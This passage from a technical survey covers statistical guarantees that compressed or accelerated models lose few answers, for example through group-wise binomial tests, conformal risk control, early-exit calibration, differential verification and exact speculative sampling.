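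The main obstacle to bounding the tail is the amount of data required. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, estimating the CVaR of the worst fraction π takes about 1/π times as many inputs as estimating an average to the same precision, or 20 times as many for the worst 5%. If no loss is observed on 1,000 inputs, the average loss can be bounded at 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the mean loss can be bounded only at 6% for the worst 5% of inputs and 30% for the worst 1%. Alvarez certified the average loss of the pruned polyp network with 465 images. Even if pruning had left every outline in that set unchanged, no valid method could have certified a mean loss below about 13% for the worst 5% of images.

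## Guarantees for groups named in advance

An operator who can name the important groups in advance, such as Finnish speakers, people over 65 or prompts longer than 50,000 tokens, can test the loss on each group's own inputs. This can give a much tighter limit than the CVaR does.

### Testing one group at a time

If the calibration inputs are independent draws from a service's traffic, the Finnish inputs among them are independent draws from its Finnish traffic, so the operator can treat them as a small calibration set and apply the binomial test. If the compressed or accelerated model loses no correct answers on them, certifying a 5% limit on the loss rate at 95% confidence takes 59 Finnish inputs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

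With several groups, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. If 20 groups each had 59 inputs and a risk just above 5%, at least one would pass about 63% of the time. The operator can prevent this with Bonferroni's correction. Each test then needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05/20, which raises the number of inputs n to 117. For m groups, a limit α and a permitted error δ, the requirement is

n ≥ ln(m/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

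The number of groups enters only through a logarithm, so even 1,000 groups need just 194 inputs each. Having too few inputs in a group is a much bigger problem:

| Inputs from the group, with no lost answers | Upper limit on the risk, one group | Upper limit on the risk, each of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| 117 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

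The smallest groups in Gee and colleagues' Supreme Court data have three to six test cases. Even a perfect record on those cases would certify only that the loss is below 63% (for three cases) or 39% (for six).

The choice of test also matters more than the correction for the number of groups. Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 inputs with no loss for a single group, about five times as many as the binomial test requires for each of 20 groups. Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they certified stopping rules on 99 to 660 questions.

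These are minimum sizes, and a good model will often fail the test with so few inputs. A compressed or accelerated version that loses 1% of a group's answers has only a 31% chance of losing none on 117 inputs. With 20 groups of 300 inputs each, the corrected test allows up to five lost answers in each group, and the same version passes in any given group 92% of the time.

The operator can skip the correction by deploying the compressed or accelerated model either to every group or to none, because every group then has to pass, just as every risk has to pass when there are several. In principle, 59 inputs per group are then enough, but a single group that fails by chance blocks the deployment. A model with a 1% risk in all 20 groups would almost never pass with 59 inputs per group, but would pass 93% of the time with 300. The operator needs the correction to deploy only to the groups that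 pass and keep the original model for the rest.

### Random samples and deliberate oversampling

A random sample of traffic contains few inputs from rare groups. To collect 117 inputs from a group that makes up 1% of the traffic, an operator needs a sample of 11,700 on average, and about 13,600 to be 95% sure of getting them. Sampling 117 inputs separately from each of 20 groups takes only 2,340 inputs in total.

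The group tests remain valid under this oversampling because they require only a random sample within each group. The 117 Finnish inputs must therefore be a random sample of real Finnish requests. English test questions translated into Finnish would not qualify, because Finnish speakers may ask about other things and write less tidily.

Oversampling distorts the overall average. In the first section's example, a calibration set that was half Finnish would raise the measured average loss from 2% to 10%. The operator can correct this by weighting each group's loss by its share of the traffic, but the binomial test and the conformal rule no longer apply to the pooled sample. If the groups do not overlap and together include everyone, the operator does not need to test the average separately, because a risk of at most 5% in every group implies an average of at most 5%.

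### One setting for everyone or one per group

Suppose English questions can use an exit threshold of 0.60, which saves 40% of the computation, while Finnish questions need a threshold of 0.90, which saves 10%. If a tenth of the questions are in Finnish, using 0.90 for every question saves 10% overall, while using separate thresholds saves 37%.

With separate thresholds, the system has to know which group each request belongs to before it answers, whereas a single threshold requires this information only for the calibration set. The operator must also be willing to treat groups differently, which is easier to defend when the groups are long and short prompts than when they are older and younger users.

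An operator who needs only a guarantee in expectation can run the conformal rule separately in each group, without dividing an error probability among the groups. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that this keeps the expected loss on a future input from each group at or below α, again provided that every input's loss is monotone in the setting.

For a 5% limit on lost answers, the rule needs at least 19 inputs per group. With fewer, it uses the most cautious setting, which is normally the original model. Aldirawi and Guo prove that when the calibration inputs show no losses, no other deterministic rule can do better without further assumptions or data from outside the group. Suppose there are 18 calibration inputs and one future input, and exactly one of the 19 loses its answer at every setting except the most cautious. The future input is that one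 with probability 1/19, or 5.3%, and the operator then sees 18 inputs with no losses. Any rule that chooses a less cautious setting after seeing no losses therefore has an expected loss above 5%.

The same paper compares shared and separate thresholds on 2,428 eye photographs, which a classifier grades from 0 to 4 for diabetic damage. The classifier returns a list of plausible grades, and the loss is the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade on the list. With one threshold calibrated to keep the average loss at 0.1, the loss for severe cases (grades 3 and 4) was 0.208. Aldirawi and Guo then tried two ways of protecting four overlapping groups of grades. A single threshold strict enough for every group gave lists of 2.52 grades on average, compared with 2.32 for separate thresholds. The severe cases determined the single threshold, and the loss for healthy eyes fell to 0.002, far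 lower than necessary.

The difference grew when the severe group had too few photographs to calibrate. The shared threshold then had to be so strict that the lists contained an average of 4.99 of the five grades, compared with 3.77 with separate thresholds. In two simulations with other losses, however, a shared threshold gave shorter lists.

The groups in this experiment depend on the true grade, which is unknown when the classifier runs. Lists can still account for these groups, because each candidate grade can have its own threshold. An operator cannot choose a separate exit threshold or token budget for each group defined this way. For example, token dropping loses many answers to questions about objects that really are in the photograph. The operator can test the loss within that group on labelled data, but cannot give the group its own setting, because it is unknown which questions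 belong to it when the system runs.

### Overlapping groups

One person can belong to several groups, such as Finnish speakers, people over 65 and writers of long prompts. This overlap is not a problem when everyone gets the same setting. The operator tests that setting in each group, counting each input in every group it belongs to. The same correction as before applies because it does not require the tests to be independent.

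The overall average still needs its own test, because it can show a larger loss than any of the listed groups. Suppose the traffic has three equal parts, A, B and C, and the compressed model loses 10% of the answers in A and C and none in B. The groups "A or B" and "B or C" each lose 5%, but the overall loss is 6.7%. Aldirawi and Guo recommend adding the whole population to the list of groups.

If each group has its own setting, the operator has to decide which one to use for an input that belongs to several groups. One option is to split the population into every combination of memberships, but ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them nearly empty. One of Aldirawi and Guo's simulations used three yes-or-no attributes and 100 calibration inputs. Many of the eight combinations had too little data, so their inputs received the full list of labels. As a result, the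 lists averaged 6.3 of the 8 possible labels, compared with 4.6 when the groups were not split.

The other option is to calibrate each group as a whole and give every input the most cautious setting among its groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach for prediction sets. The approach requires monotone losses, meaning that a stricter threshold never makes an answer worse. Otherwise, the guarantee for Finnish speakers no longer holds when a 70-year-old Finnish speaker gets the stricter threshold for older people. Early exit often violates this condition, so it is safer there to use a single setting tested in every group.

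### Guarantees about coverage

Most research on group guarantees is about prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels. The guarantees are for coverage, which is how often the set includes the right label. A poor model can have excellent coverage, as with the pruned language models, but an operator can still adapt some of these methods to lost answers.

Giving each input its most cautious threshold makes the lists longer than necessary. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, instead add up an adjustment for each group. An input x gets the threshold

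f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ λ_g,

where f₀ is a starting threshold and the sum runs over the groups that contain x. The list includes every label whose score s is at most f(x). To reach a coverage of q, Jung and colleagues choose the adjustments that minimise the pinball loss, which charges q for each unit by which the right label's score exceeds the threshold and 1 − q for each unit by which it falls below. If λ_g rises slightly, the average pinball loss within group g changes at the rate

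(1 − q)·P(s ≤ f | g) − q·P(s > f | g) = P(s ≤ f | g) − q.

This rate is zero at the minimum, so the lists contain the right label for a share q of every group, no matter how the groups overlap.

This balance holds for the distribution used in the fit. On future inputs, it holds approximately, with high probability, if the scores are spread smoothly. In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration inputs, coverage was almost exactly the 90% target in every group, while the most cautious threshold gave coverage above 90% in nearly all of them. A second algorithm provides multivalid coverage, which must also hold among members of a group with the same threshold. Its worst-case theorem requires far more than 92,928 inputs, even under favourable conditions. In the same simulation, however, the algorithm came within about one percentage point of the target.

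Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found that the pinball fit can fall well short of its target even on samples that look large. Their own method guarantees, for any sample size and any finite collection of groups 𝒢, that the coverage in each group G lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + |𝒢|/((n + 1)·P(G)).

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. With 20 groups and 10,000 inputs, average coverage in a group that makes up 2% of the population could exceed the target by up to 10 percentage points, but would never fall below it.

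These methods can bound lost or changed answers when each input has a cut-off below which the cheaper version fails. For example, if the first answer in Tan and colleagues' two-attempt system differs from the original model's, the system returns it only when its confidence reaches the threshold. The operator can use that confidence as the input's score and score every other input zero. An answer then changes only if its score reaches the threshold, so a threshold above 95% of a group's scores limits changed answers to 5% of that group. Most scores would be exactly zero, which violates Jung and colleagues' smoothness condition but not the conditions of Gibbs and colleagues' theorem. The published experiments concern prediction sets, so it is unclear how much computation this approach would save.

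### Guarantees about other losses

*Fair Risk Control* (Zhang, Roth and Zhang, 2024) extends group adjustments to other errors, such as the share of an object's pixels that a model misses. Its algorithm repeatedly finds a group whose error is too high and adjusts the output for that group's members. Dilution weakens the guarantee for small groups, though. The guarantee limits a group's excess error averaged over the whole population, with non-members counted as zero, so a tolerance of 1% allows an average excess of up to 50% within a group that makes up 2% of the inputs.

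An operator with a finished model and a long list of groups can audit the model with the method in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023), which bounds any performance measure for all groups simultaneously. The method resamples the test data many times and records how far the group averages stray from their original values. This accounts for the overlap between groups, which dividing δ by the number of groups ignores. One example in the paper bounds the coverage of a prediction set on 1,275 overlapping intervals at once. The confidence level is approximate in finite samples and becomes exact as the sample grows, so the binomial test is a better choice for small groups.

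Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying groups that a model serves well and flagging groups that it serves badly. They consider a false certificate worse than a false alarm, so their certification method limits the chance of making even one error, while their flagging method limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. They demonstrated flagging on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 groups formed from race, gender and age.

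*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model when the confidence intervals for its group differences contain zero. Applied to accuracy loss, this rule would reward operators for collecting little data, because a group with very few inputs has such a wide interval that it nearly always passes. The operator should instead require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit on accuracy loss, so that collecting more data from a well-served group makes it easier to pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise argues for measures that encourage people to gather more data.

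| Method | What it bounds | Guarantee within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test in each group | Lost or changed answers | High probability, any sample size |
| Aldirawi and Guo | Bounded, monotone losses | In expectation, any sample size |
| Barber and colleagues | Coverage | In expectation, any sample size, for groups above a chosen size |
| Jung and colleagues | Coverage | High probability, approximate, for smoothly spread scores |
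| Gibbs and colleagues | Coverage | In expectation, any sample size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coverage and some other errors | High probability, weaker for small groups |
| Cherian and Candès | Any average performance measure | High confidence in large samples |

### Groups formed by stopping early

Acceleration can itself divide inputs into groups. When a system stops early on some inputs and runs in full on others, all the lost answers come from the inputs that stopped early. Suppose 20% of inputs stop at the first step and lose 25% of their answers, 30% stop at the fifth step and lose 10%, and the other 50% run in full. The average loss is 8%, which meets a 10% limit, but the loss is 16% among all inputs that stopped early and 25% among those that stopped at the first step.

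Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, studied this problem for models that read their input piece by piece. A language model answering a question about a long document, for example, could stop reading once it has found the answer. The loss is 1 if the model would have been right after reading everything and is wrong when it stops. If τ is the step at which the model stops, they want

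P(E[loss | τ ≤ t] ≤ α for every t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where t starts from the first step at which any input can stop. The last value of t includes every input, so this also limits the average loss.

They use a separate confidence threshold at each step, which makes the search hard. With ten steps and a grid of 101 thresholds, plus the option of not stopping, there are about 10²⁰ combinations. Their method reduces these to a short list in two stages, each with its own half of the calibration data:

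1. On the first half, the method sets the thresholds in order, starting with the first step. At each step t it picks the lowest threshold for which the observed loss among all inputs stopped by t is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, the model may not stop at that step. The result is only a candidate, because it leaves no margin for chance.
2. On the second half, the method starts with a rule that can stop only at the last step, then allows stopping at the last two steps, and so on backwards. For each rule, it runs a binomial test on the inputs stopped by t, for every t at which the rule could have stopped some input. The rule passes only if all these tests pass at level δ. The method ends at the first failure and keeps the last rule that passed.

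The second stage is fixed-sequence testing with the largest of several p-values, so it needs no further correction. The method reaches the earliest steps last, which is sensible because they have the fewest stopped inputs and usually the largest losses.

Ringel and colleagues tested this on QuALITY, a set of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about long texts. They divided each text into ten parts and had the language model Vicuna-13B choose among the four options after each part. They calibrated on 3,073 questions and tested on the other 1,536, with a limit of 10% and δ = 1%, and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits. A single threshold with a guarantee on the average kept the average loss within the limit, but the loss among questions that stopped early tended to exceed it. Many of those questions stopped after the first part of the text. The two-stage method kept the loss below 10%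 at every t, but the model read 83% of the text on average, compared with 48% with the single threshold.

The tradeoff varied widely across five other tasks, which used shorter series of measurements, such as satellite readings of farmland and recordings of pen strokes. The limit was again 10%.

| Dataset | Loss among the earliest 20% to stop, average guarantee | Same, two-stage method | Share of input read, average guarantee | Same, two-stage method |
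|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiselac | 8.1% | 6.4% | 21% | 22% |
| ElectricDevices | 11.7% | 3.0% | 47% | 55% |
| PenDigits | 8.6% | 4.9% | 45% | 57% |
| Crop | 17.1% | 5.7% | 58% | 45% |
| WalkingSittingStanding | 0.4% | 3.3% | 13% | 6% |

Under the average guarantee, the loss on the 20% of inputs where the model stopped earliest was above the limit in two of the five tasks. The two-stage method has a stronger guarantee, yet it read less of the input in two tasks. Ringel and colleagues attribute this to its separate threshold for each step, which a method with only an average guarantee could also use.

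The guarantee limits the loss over all inputs stopped by step t combined, so it is weaker than a separate limit for the inputs stopped at each step. Suppose 300 inputs stop at the first step and lose 6 answers, and 50 stop at the second step and lose 20. The combined loss by the second step is 26 out of 350, or 7.4%, which meets the limit. But the inputs stopped at the second step lost 40% of their answers, and the combined figure hides this because those stopped at the first step lost only 2%.

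Ringel and colleagues say that controlling the loss at each exact step is infeasible without unrealistic assumptions, citing results about single inputs. This claim seems too strong when there are only a few steps. Under a fixed rule, the inputs that stop at step 2 are an ordinary group, so the binomial test applies to them. With a 10% limit and δ = 1%, the test requires 44 inputs with no lost answers at each step where the model may stop. Their second half of the QuALITY data had roughly 1,500 questions for ten steps, so the test could have been possible at many of those steps. With 206 steps, as in one of their other tasks, most steps would have too few inputs, and limiting the loss over all inputs stopped so far is a reasonable compromise.

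### Who chooses the groups

A group guarantee protects only the groups on a list, which the operator usually writes. Groups with little data are the easiest to leave off. Jung and colleagues, testing their methods on US census data, defined groups for five of the nine race codes and left out the four with the fewest people. That is reasonable in an experiment on coverage, but an operator who did the same would leave the rarest groups without a guarantee. Merging them into an "other" group would give a guarantee for the merged group as a whole, but not for each group in it. The operator can collect more data from these groups, or keep serving them the original model until there is enough.

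Separate tests by language and by age also provide little information about older Finnish speakers. Five languages, four age bands and three ranges of prompt length make 60 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 5% in all 60, each combination needs 139 inputs with no lost answers, for a total of 8,340. The list of groups should be based on evidence of where losses occur. It should include long inputs, hard problems and questions that depend on a small part of an image, as well as demographic groups.

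### When group labels are missing

Many services do not know their users' age or ethnicity. A single setting can still have a group guarantee if the operator can collect this information for the calibration set alone, for example by paying volunteers to contribute requests. The volunteers have to resemble the rest of their group. Cherian and Candès point out that the model does not need to use the attributes that define a group.

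Without such labels, the operator may use a classifier to guess who belongs to the group, but the guarantee then covers the people it selects. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of Finnish speakers, 90% of the people it selects really are Finnish speakers, and the tested loss among those selected is at most 5%. The Finnish speakers it finds could have a loss of up to 5%/0.9 = 5.6%. The test says nothing about the 20% it misses, who could lose every answer, so the limit for all Finnish speakers is

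0.8 × 5.6% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

The people a group guarantee misses may well be those who mix languages or write in dialect, and the compressed or accelerated model may work worst for them. The guarantee can also miss people who decline to state their age or ethnicity, but the operator can at least test "not stated" as a separate group.

### Groups picked after the losses are known

The binomial test assumes that the operator fixed the groups before seeing which answers were lost. Otherwise, an operator whose compressed or accelerated model fails the test for people over 65 could try 60, 62 or 70 instead and report whichever cutoff passes. If the operator tries ten cutoffs, and each gives a group whose risk is above the limit but which has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%. Searching for badly served groups can also make a group look badly served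 when its risk is no higher than that of the others. If 1,000 inputs each have a 5% risk and the operator divides them at random into 100 groups of ten, there is about a 68% chance that some group loses at least three answers.

Searching the data for groups is still useful, because nobody can think of every group in advance. The simplest valid method is to look for groups in one half of the data and test them on the other. Another is to specify a large collection of groups in advance, such as every combination of language, age and prompt length, and compute limits that hold for all of them together. The operator can then report any group in the collection, even one chosen after seeing the results.

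*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a method that uses the data more efficiently than a simple split. It starts with the whole population as the candidate group and repeatedly removes part of it, using only the data points already outside the group to decide what to remove next. The points still inside remain a fair random sample of the current group, so the analyst can test the group's average at each step, using part of the permitted error for each test. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the chance of reporting a group whose average is at or below the chosen cut-off is at most the permitted error at any sample size.

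An operator could use this method to decide which users to serve with the cheaper version. If the outcome is 1 for every answer that is not lost and the cut-off is 95%, the method looks for a group whose loss is below 5%. The operator would send that group's requests to the cheaper version and everyone else's to the original model. The 5% limit would apply to the group's average, so smaller groups within it could still lose more.

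## Why samples cannot certify every input, and what can

A group guarantee still averages over the people in the group. Someone with one important question would rather know that the compressed or accelerated model will still answer it correctly if the original does. A short proof shows that tests on other inputs cannot establish this without further assumptions.

### Two worlds that look the same

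Suppose an operator tests a compressed model on n inputs and it loses no answers. In world A, the model never loses an answer. In world B, it loses every answer in a small region of inputs that makes up a fraction q of the traffic, and none elsewhere. The test results can differ only if a test input falls in that region, and the chance that none does is (1 − q)ⁿ.

Now suppose the operator has a procedure that reads the test results and certifies some inputs as safe. It is valid if, in every possible world, it has at most a probability δ of certifying any given input whose answer the model loses. Let c be the probability that it certifies a particular input x in world A, and choose the region in world B so that it contains x. The test results are the same in both worlds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the procedure certifies x in world B with probability at least c − (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ). The model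 fails on x there, so this cannot exceed δ, and

c ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If x rarely appears in the traffic, the region around it can be tiny, and the right-hand side is then barely more than δ. With δ = 5%, a valid procedure certifies x only about 5% of the time, even if the model is perfect. An operator could do about as well by ignoring the test results and certifying each input at random 5% of the time.

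The proof uses four premises:

- The sample is finite. More data shrinks the region that can hide but never removes it. Three million inputs without a loss rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure that affects more than one input in a million.
- The operator assumes nothing about how losses vary from one input to the next. Knowing how often each input arrives would not help, because the traffic is the same in both worlds.
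- Inputs rarely repeat. If x made up 1% of the traffic, every region that contains it would too, and 1,000 test inputs would almost certainly include it.
- The operator treats the model as a black box and looks only at recorded results. The models in the two worlds have different weights, so someone who inspected the weights might be able to tell them apart.

The operator could also run both models on x itself. This would reveal a changed answer but use more computation than running the original alone. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) likewise notes that nobody can see whether a quantized medical model agrees with its original on a new case without running the original.

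### Every group above a given size

Statisticians first met this problem with prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain a numerical outcome such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure. A doctor would like an interval that is right 95% of the time for each patient. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, when no two patients are exactly alike, a method can guarantee this for every possible distribution only if its intervals have infinite average length.

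They therefore studied a weaker guarantee, coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share π of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for an overall coverage of 1 − απ, or 99.5% for α = 5% and π = 10%. The same ε/π limit that applies to diluted losses then keeps the miss rate at or below 5% in every group with at least a tenth of the population.

Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. Let L(t) be the shortest average length that achieves an overall coverage of t, for someone who knows the true distribution. If no single input has a positive probability, any method that keeps the promise for every distribution has an average length of at least

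min over c of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαπ), with c between 0 and 1.

At c = 1 this is L(1 − απ), the shortest length the crude method can achieve. Smaller values of c allow for methods that occasionally return an empty interval.

If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every patient, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations either way covers 95% of outcomes in every group. A method that has to work for all distributions cannot assume this, so it must use 2.81 standard deviations to guarantee 95% coverage in every group with a tenth of the population, and 3.48 in every group with a hundredth.

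The theorem is about the length of intervals, and a lost answer has no length, so the theorem applies to accuracy guarantees only by analogy. The two-worlds argument proves the corresponding result directly. Suppose a model chooses its words at random. In world C, every input has a 5% chance of losing its answer. In world D, 5% of inputs always lose it and the rest never do, and the bad inputs are scattered without pattern. If no input appears twice in the sample, the results look the same in both worlds, with about one loss in 20 inputs. Yet every group loses 5% of its answers in world C, while some group with a tenth of the traffic loses half of its answers in world D. Because the samples look the same, a test that rarely approves the model in world D must also rarely approve it in world C. To keep the loss below 5% in every group with a tenth of the traffic, the operator has to show that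 the average loss is below 0.5%, which is the limit that CVaR gives for 0–1 losses.

### Fewer groups

The simplest way out is to promise less. The tests for groups named in advance work because the list is short, and Barber and colleagues show how long it can become before the difficulty returns. They measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can divide in every possible way. If this is well below πn/(log n)², their own method gives intervals close to the best of their kind. If it is at least 2n + 2 for almost any choice of points, protecting the groups in the collection is as hard as protecting every group. (This second result is for methods that are valid for all exchangeable data.)

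One natural collection of groups consists of all neighbourhoods, each containing every input within some distance of a given input. The collection's VC dimension is one more than the number of values that describe an input. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, so with 1,535 or fewer calibration photographs, covering every neighbourhood is no easier than covering every group.

Lazem and Teahan needed only two groups, acceptances and rejections. They tested language models that accept or reject findings extracted from patients' records. A 4-bit version decides when the gap between its scores for the two options reaches a threshold, and the original decides otherwise. With a single threshold and a 5% limit on changed decisions overall, 17.4% of the rejections by one model, OpenBioLLM-70B, differed from the original's decisions. Each rejection removes a finding from the output.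 They then set a separate threshold for each kind of decision and tested each against the 5% limit. In their main analysis, three of the eleven models had to send every rejection to the original, one of them because it had made only four rejections in the calibration data. In a stricter analysis, which provides the formal guarantee, the systems needed between 27% and 48% of the originals' resources, measured by the number of bits in the weights. The guarantee applies separately to acceptances and rejections, but it does not cover the decision for an individual patient.

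### Inputs that repeat

A service whose users choose from 50 preset questions can test all 50, so it doesn't have to infer results for untested questions. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied how much repetition is enough when the list of possible inputs is much longer. They sought an interval for the average outcome at a new input, which for an operator could be the chance of losing the answer to that input. The result depends on the effective support size M, the smallest number of distinct inputs that make up most of the traffic.

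If the number of distinct inputs, M, is much larger than n², a sample of n inputs will probably contain no repeats. The intervals then stay wide however large n is, provided that outcomes vary when the same input recurs. If M is well below n², their length can shrink in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 10,000 calibration inputs, the dividing line is around 100 million distinct inputs, so the method can work even when most inputs never appear in the sample. It starts from a guess at the outcome for each input and uses the few repeated inputs to estimate how far off the guess is. The guarantee is an average over future inputs, so the interval for a particular input can still be wrong.

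An operator can also run the model several times on each calibration input, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Two independent runs both lose the answer on 0.25% of inputs in world C and on 5% in world D, so repeated runs can distinguish the two worlds. Rerunning helps only with randomness in the model's answers and gives no information about inputs outside the sample.

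### Inputs that are close together

Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar losses. Suppose a graded loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. If the loss at a tested input is ℓ, the loss at any input within a distance r of it is at most

ℓ + K·r.

If K = 2 and the measured loss at an input is 0.01, the loss at a distance of 0.05 from that input is at most 0.11. This rules out World B, at least near the tested inputs, because the loss cannot jump from zero to one.

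Under this assumption, the amount of data needed rises steeply with d, the number of values that describe an input. Lee and Barber report that, under the same kind of smoothness, intervals for an average outcome can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of samples. Halving their length takes 8 times as much data when d is 1 and 4,096 times as much when d is 10. The operator also has to know K, because no method can estimate the smoothness from the data and still give valid intervals as short as those possible when K is known.

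The assumption that small changes in input cause only small changes in loss is more plausible for sensor readings than for sentences. Adding "not" to a question changes one word but may reverse the right answer. A 0–1 loss, which marks each answer right or wrong, always jumps somewhere, so the operator has to apply the assumption to the model's scores instead and check that the top option has a large enough lead.

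### Proving that two networks agree

An operator who has the weights of both models can try to prove that their outputs are close everywhere in a region, without sampling at all. Researchers call this differential verification. As *NeuroDiff* (2020) describes, the tool takes two networks f and f′, a box of permitted inputs X and a tolerance ε, and tries to prove that

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

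This also limits when the answer can change. If every score moves by at most ε, the top option's score can fall by ε and a rival's can rise by ε, so the answer can change only if the original model's two best scores are within 2ε of each other.

Bounding each network separately works badly. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.234, which quantization rounds to 0.2, and its input x lies between 0 and 1. The original's output is between 0 and 0.234 and the rounded network's is between 0 and 0.2, so from these ranges alone the difference could be anything from −0.2 to 0.234. In fact it is 0.034x, which never exceeds 0.034. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that two leading tools for single networks struggled to prove that a network was equal to an identical copy of itself. That paper introduced the remedy, which is to track the difference itself from layer to layer. If h is the original's input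 to a layer and e is the difference that has built up so far, the difference after the layer's weights is

(W − W′)h + W′e.

The first term is the new error from this layer's changed weights, and the second is the error carried forward from earlier layers. Each neuron then typically replaces negative values with zero, which cannot increase the difference. Verifiers keep such expressions as functions of x for as long as possible. If the final range is too wide, they can split the box in two and try again on each half.

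*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether two such networks always give the same top answer is coNP-complete, as an earlier paper by some of the same researchers had shown for the ε version. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long on some networks. Small networks are still manageable in practice. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the paper's tool, VeryDiff, proved ε-closeness in 150 test cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast on the cases both solved.

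It is usually impossible to prove that a pruned network gives the same answers as the original throughout a large region, because pruning changes some of them. Teuber and colleagues instead prove that the answers match wherever the original's confidence is above some level, such as 90%. On networks that classify showers of particles at CERN, VeryDiff proved such a property in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. With such a proof, an operator would know that pruning changed answers in the region only where the original was unsure, though the original may also be wrong where it is confident.

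Recent tools can handle networks with roughly 20 million weights. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) tested an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. Each proof covers one photograph in which 30 pixels may vary. With 5% of the network pruned, the worst-case method proved that the scores stay within 0.075 of the original's when those pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to 0.31. A probabilistic version extended the range to 0.37 by requiring closeness for only 99.99% of the possible pixel values. That percentage assumes that the pixel values vary randomly and independently, so it is not the share of users' photographs on which the scores would stay close.

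*QEBVerif* (2022) handles rounding of both the weights and the numbers passed between layers, while earlier differential tools handled only rounded weights. *MUC-G4* (2025) is meant to save time by reusing parts of a proof about the original network. Those parts carried over well to quantized networks but less well to pruned ones, whose neurons behave less like the original's. The method was still slow overall.

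None of these results covers a large language model or any network close to that size. Llama-3.1-70B has about 3,500 times as many weights as the classifier in *SimCert*, and Li, Song and Li leave transformers, the design language models use, to future work. Part of the difficulty is that a box of slightly altered pixels has no obvious counterpart for text.

A proof also covers only the arithmetic it describes. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) notes that its computer-checked theorems do not verify that a deployed quantizer follows the stated model. In Lazem and Teahan's tests, rounding weights to 8 bits did almost no harm to any of their eleven models, but LLM.int8(), a common software implementation of 8-bit arithmetic, produced degenerate output on two models with 70 billion parameters. LLM.int8() converts intermediate values to a different 16-bit format from the one these models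 use, and the conversion failed. A correct proof about the rounded weights would not have ruled out this failure.

### Acceleration that preserves the output

Some methods need no accuracy certificate because they provably leave the original model's behaviour unchanged. The best-known is speculative sampling, the exact form of the speculative decoding described earlier. The original model checks the small model's draft using a rule that corrects the draft's errors.

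Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The original gives A a probability of p, the draft model gives it q, and q is less than p. The draft model therefore proposes B too often. The rule accepts each proposed token with probability

min(1, original's probability/draft's probability),

and if it rejects one, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely. There are three cases:

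1. The draft model proposes A, with probability q. The rule always accepts.
2. It proposes B and the rule accepts. This has probability (1 − q) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 1 − p.
3. It proposes B and the rule rejects. This has the remaining probability, p − q, and the replacement is always A.

The output is B with probability 1 − p and A with probability q + (p − q) = p, exactly the probabilities under the original model. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the rule accepts half of the proposed Bs and changes the other half to As.

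For a larger vocabulary, the replacement token has a probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are now the two models' probabilities for token x. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) both prove that token x is then output with probability p(x), because it comes from an accepted draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and from a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends this to whole texts by induction, since a sequence has the right distribution if each token has the right distribution given the tokens before it.

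The proof works for any draft model, as *LoopSpec* (2026) notes in restating it. A poor draft model therefore slows generation but does not reduce accuracy. The rule accepts a token with a probability of one minus the total variation between the two models, which is 0.7 in the example. The guarantee covers every prompt, including those that no test set contains, because the rule checks each token against the original model's probabilities. It preserves the distribution of answers rather than each individual answer, so two runs can differ, just as two runs of the original can. If the original always picks its most probable token, the accelerated system must produce the same text.

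Relaxed variants accept more drafts in exchange for a changed distribution. One of them, which *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) analyses, accepts a token x with probability

min(1, p(x)/((1 − a)·q(x))),

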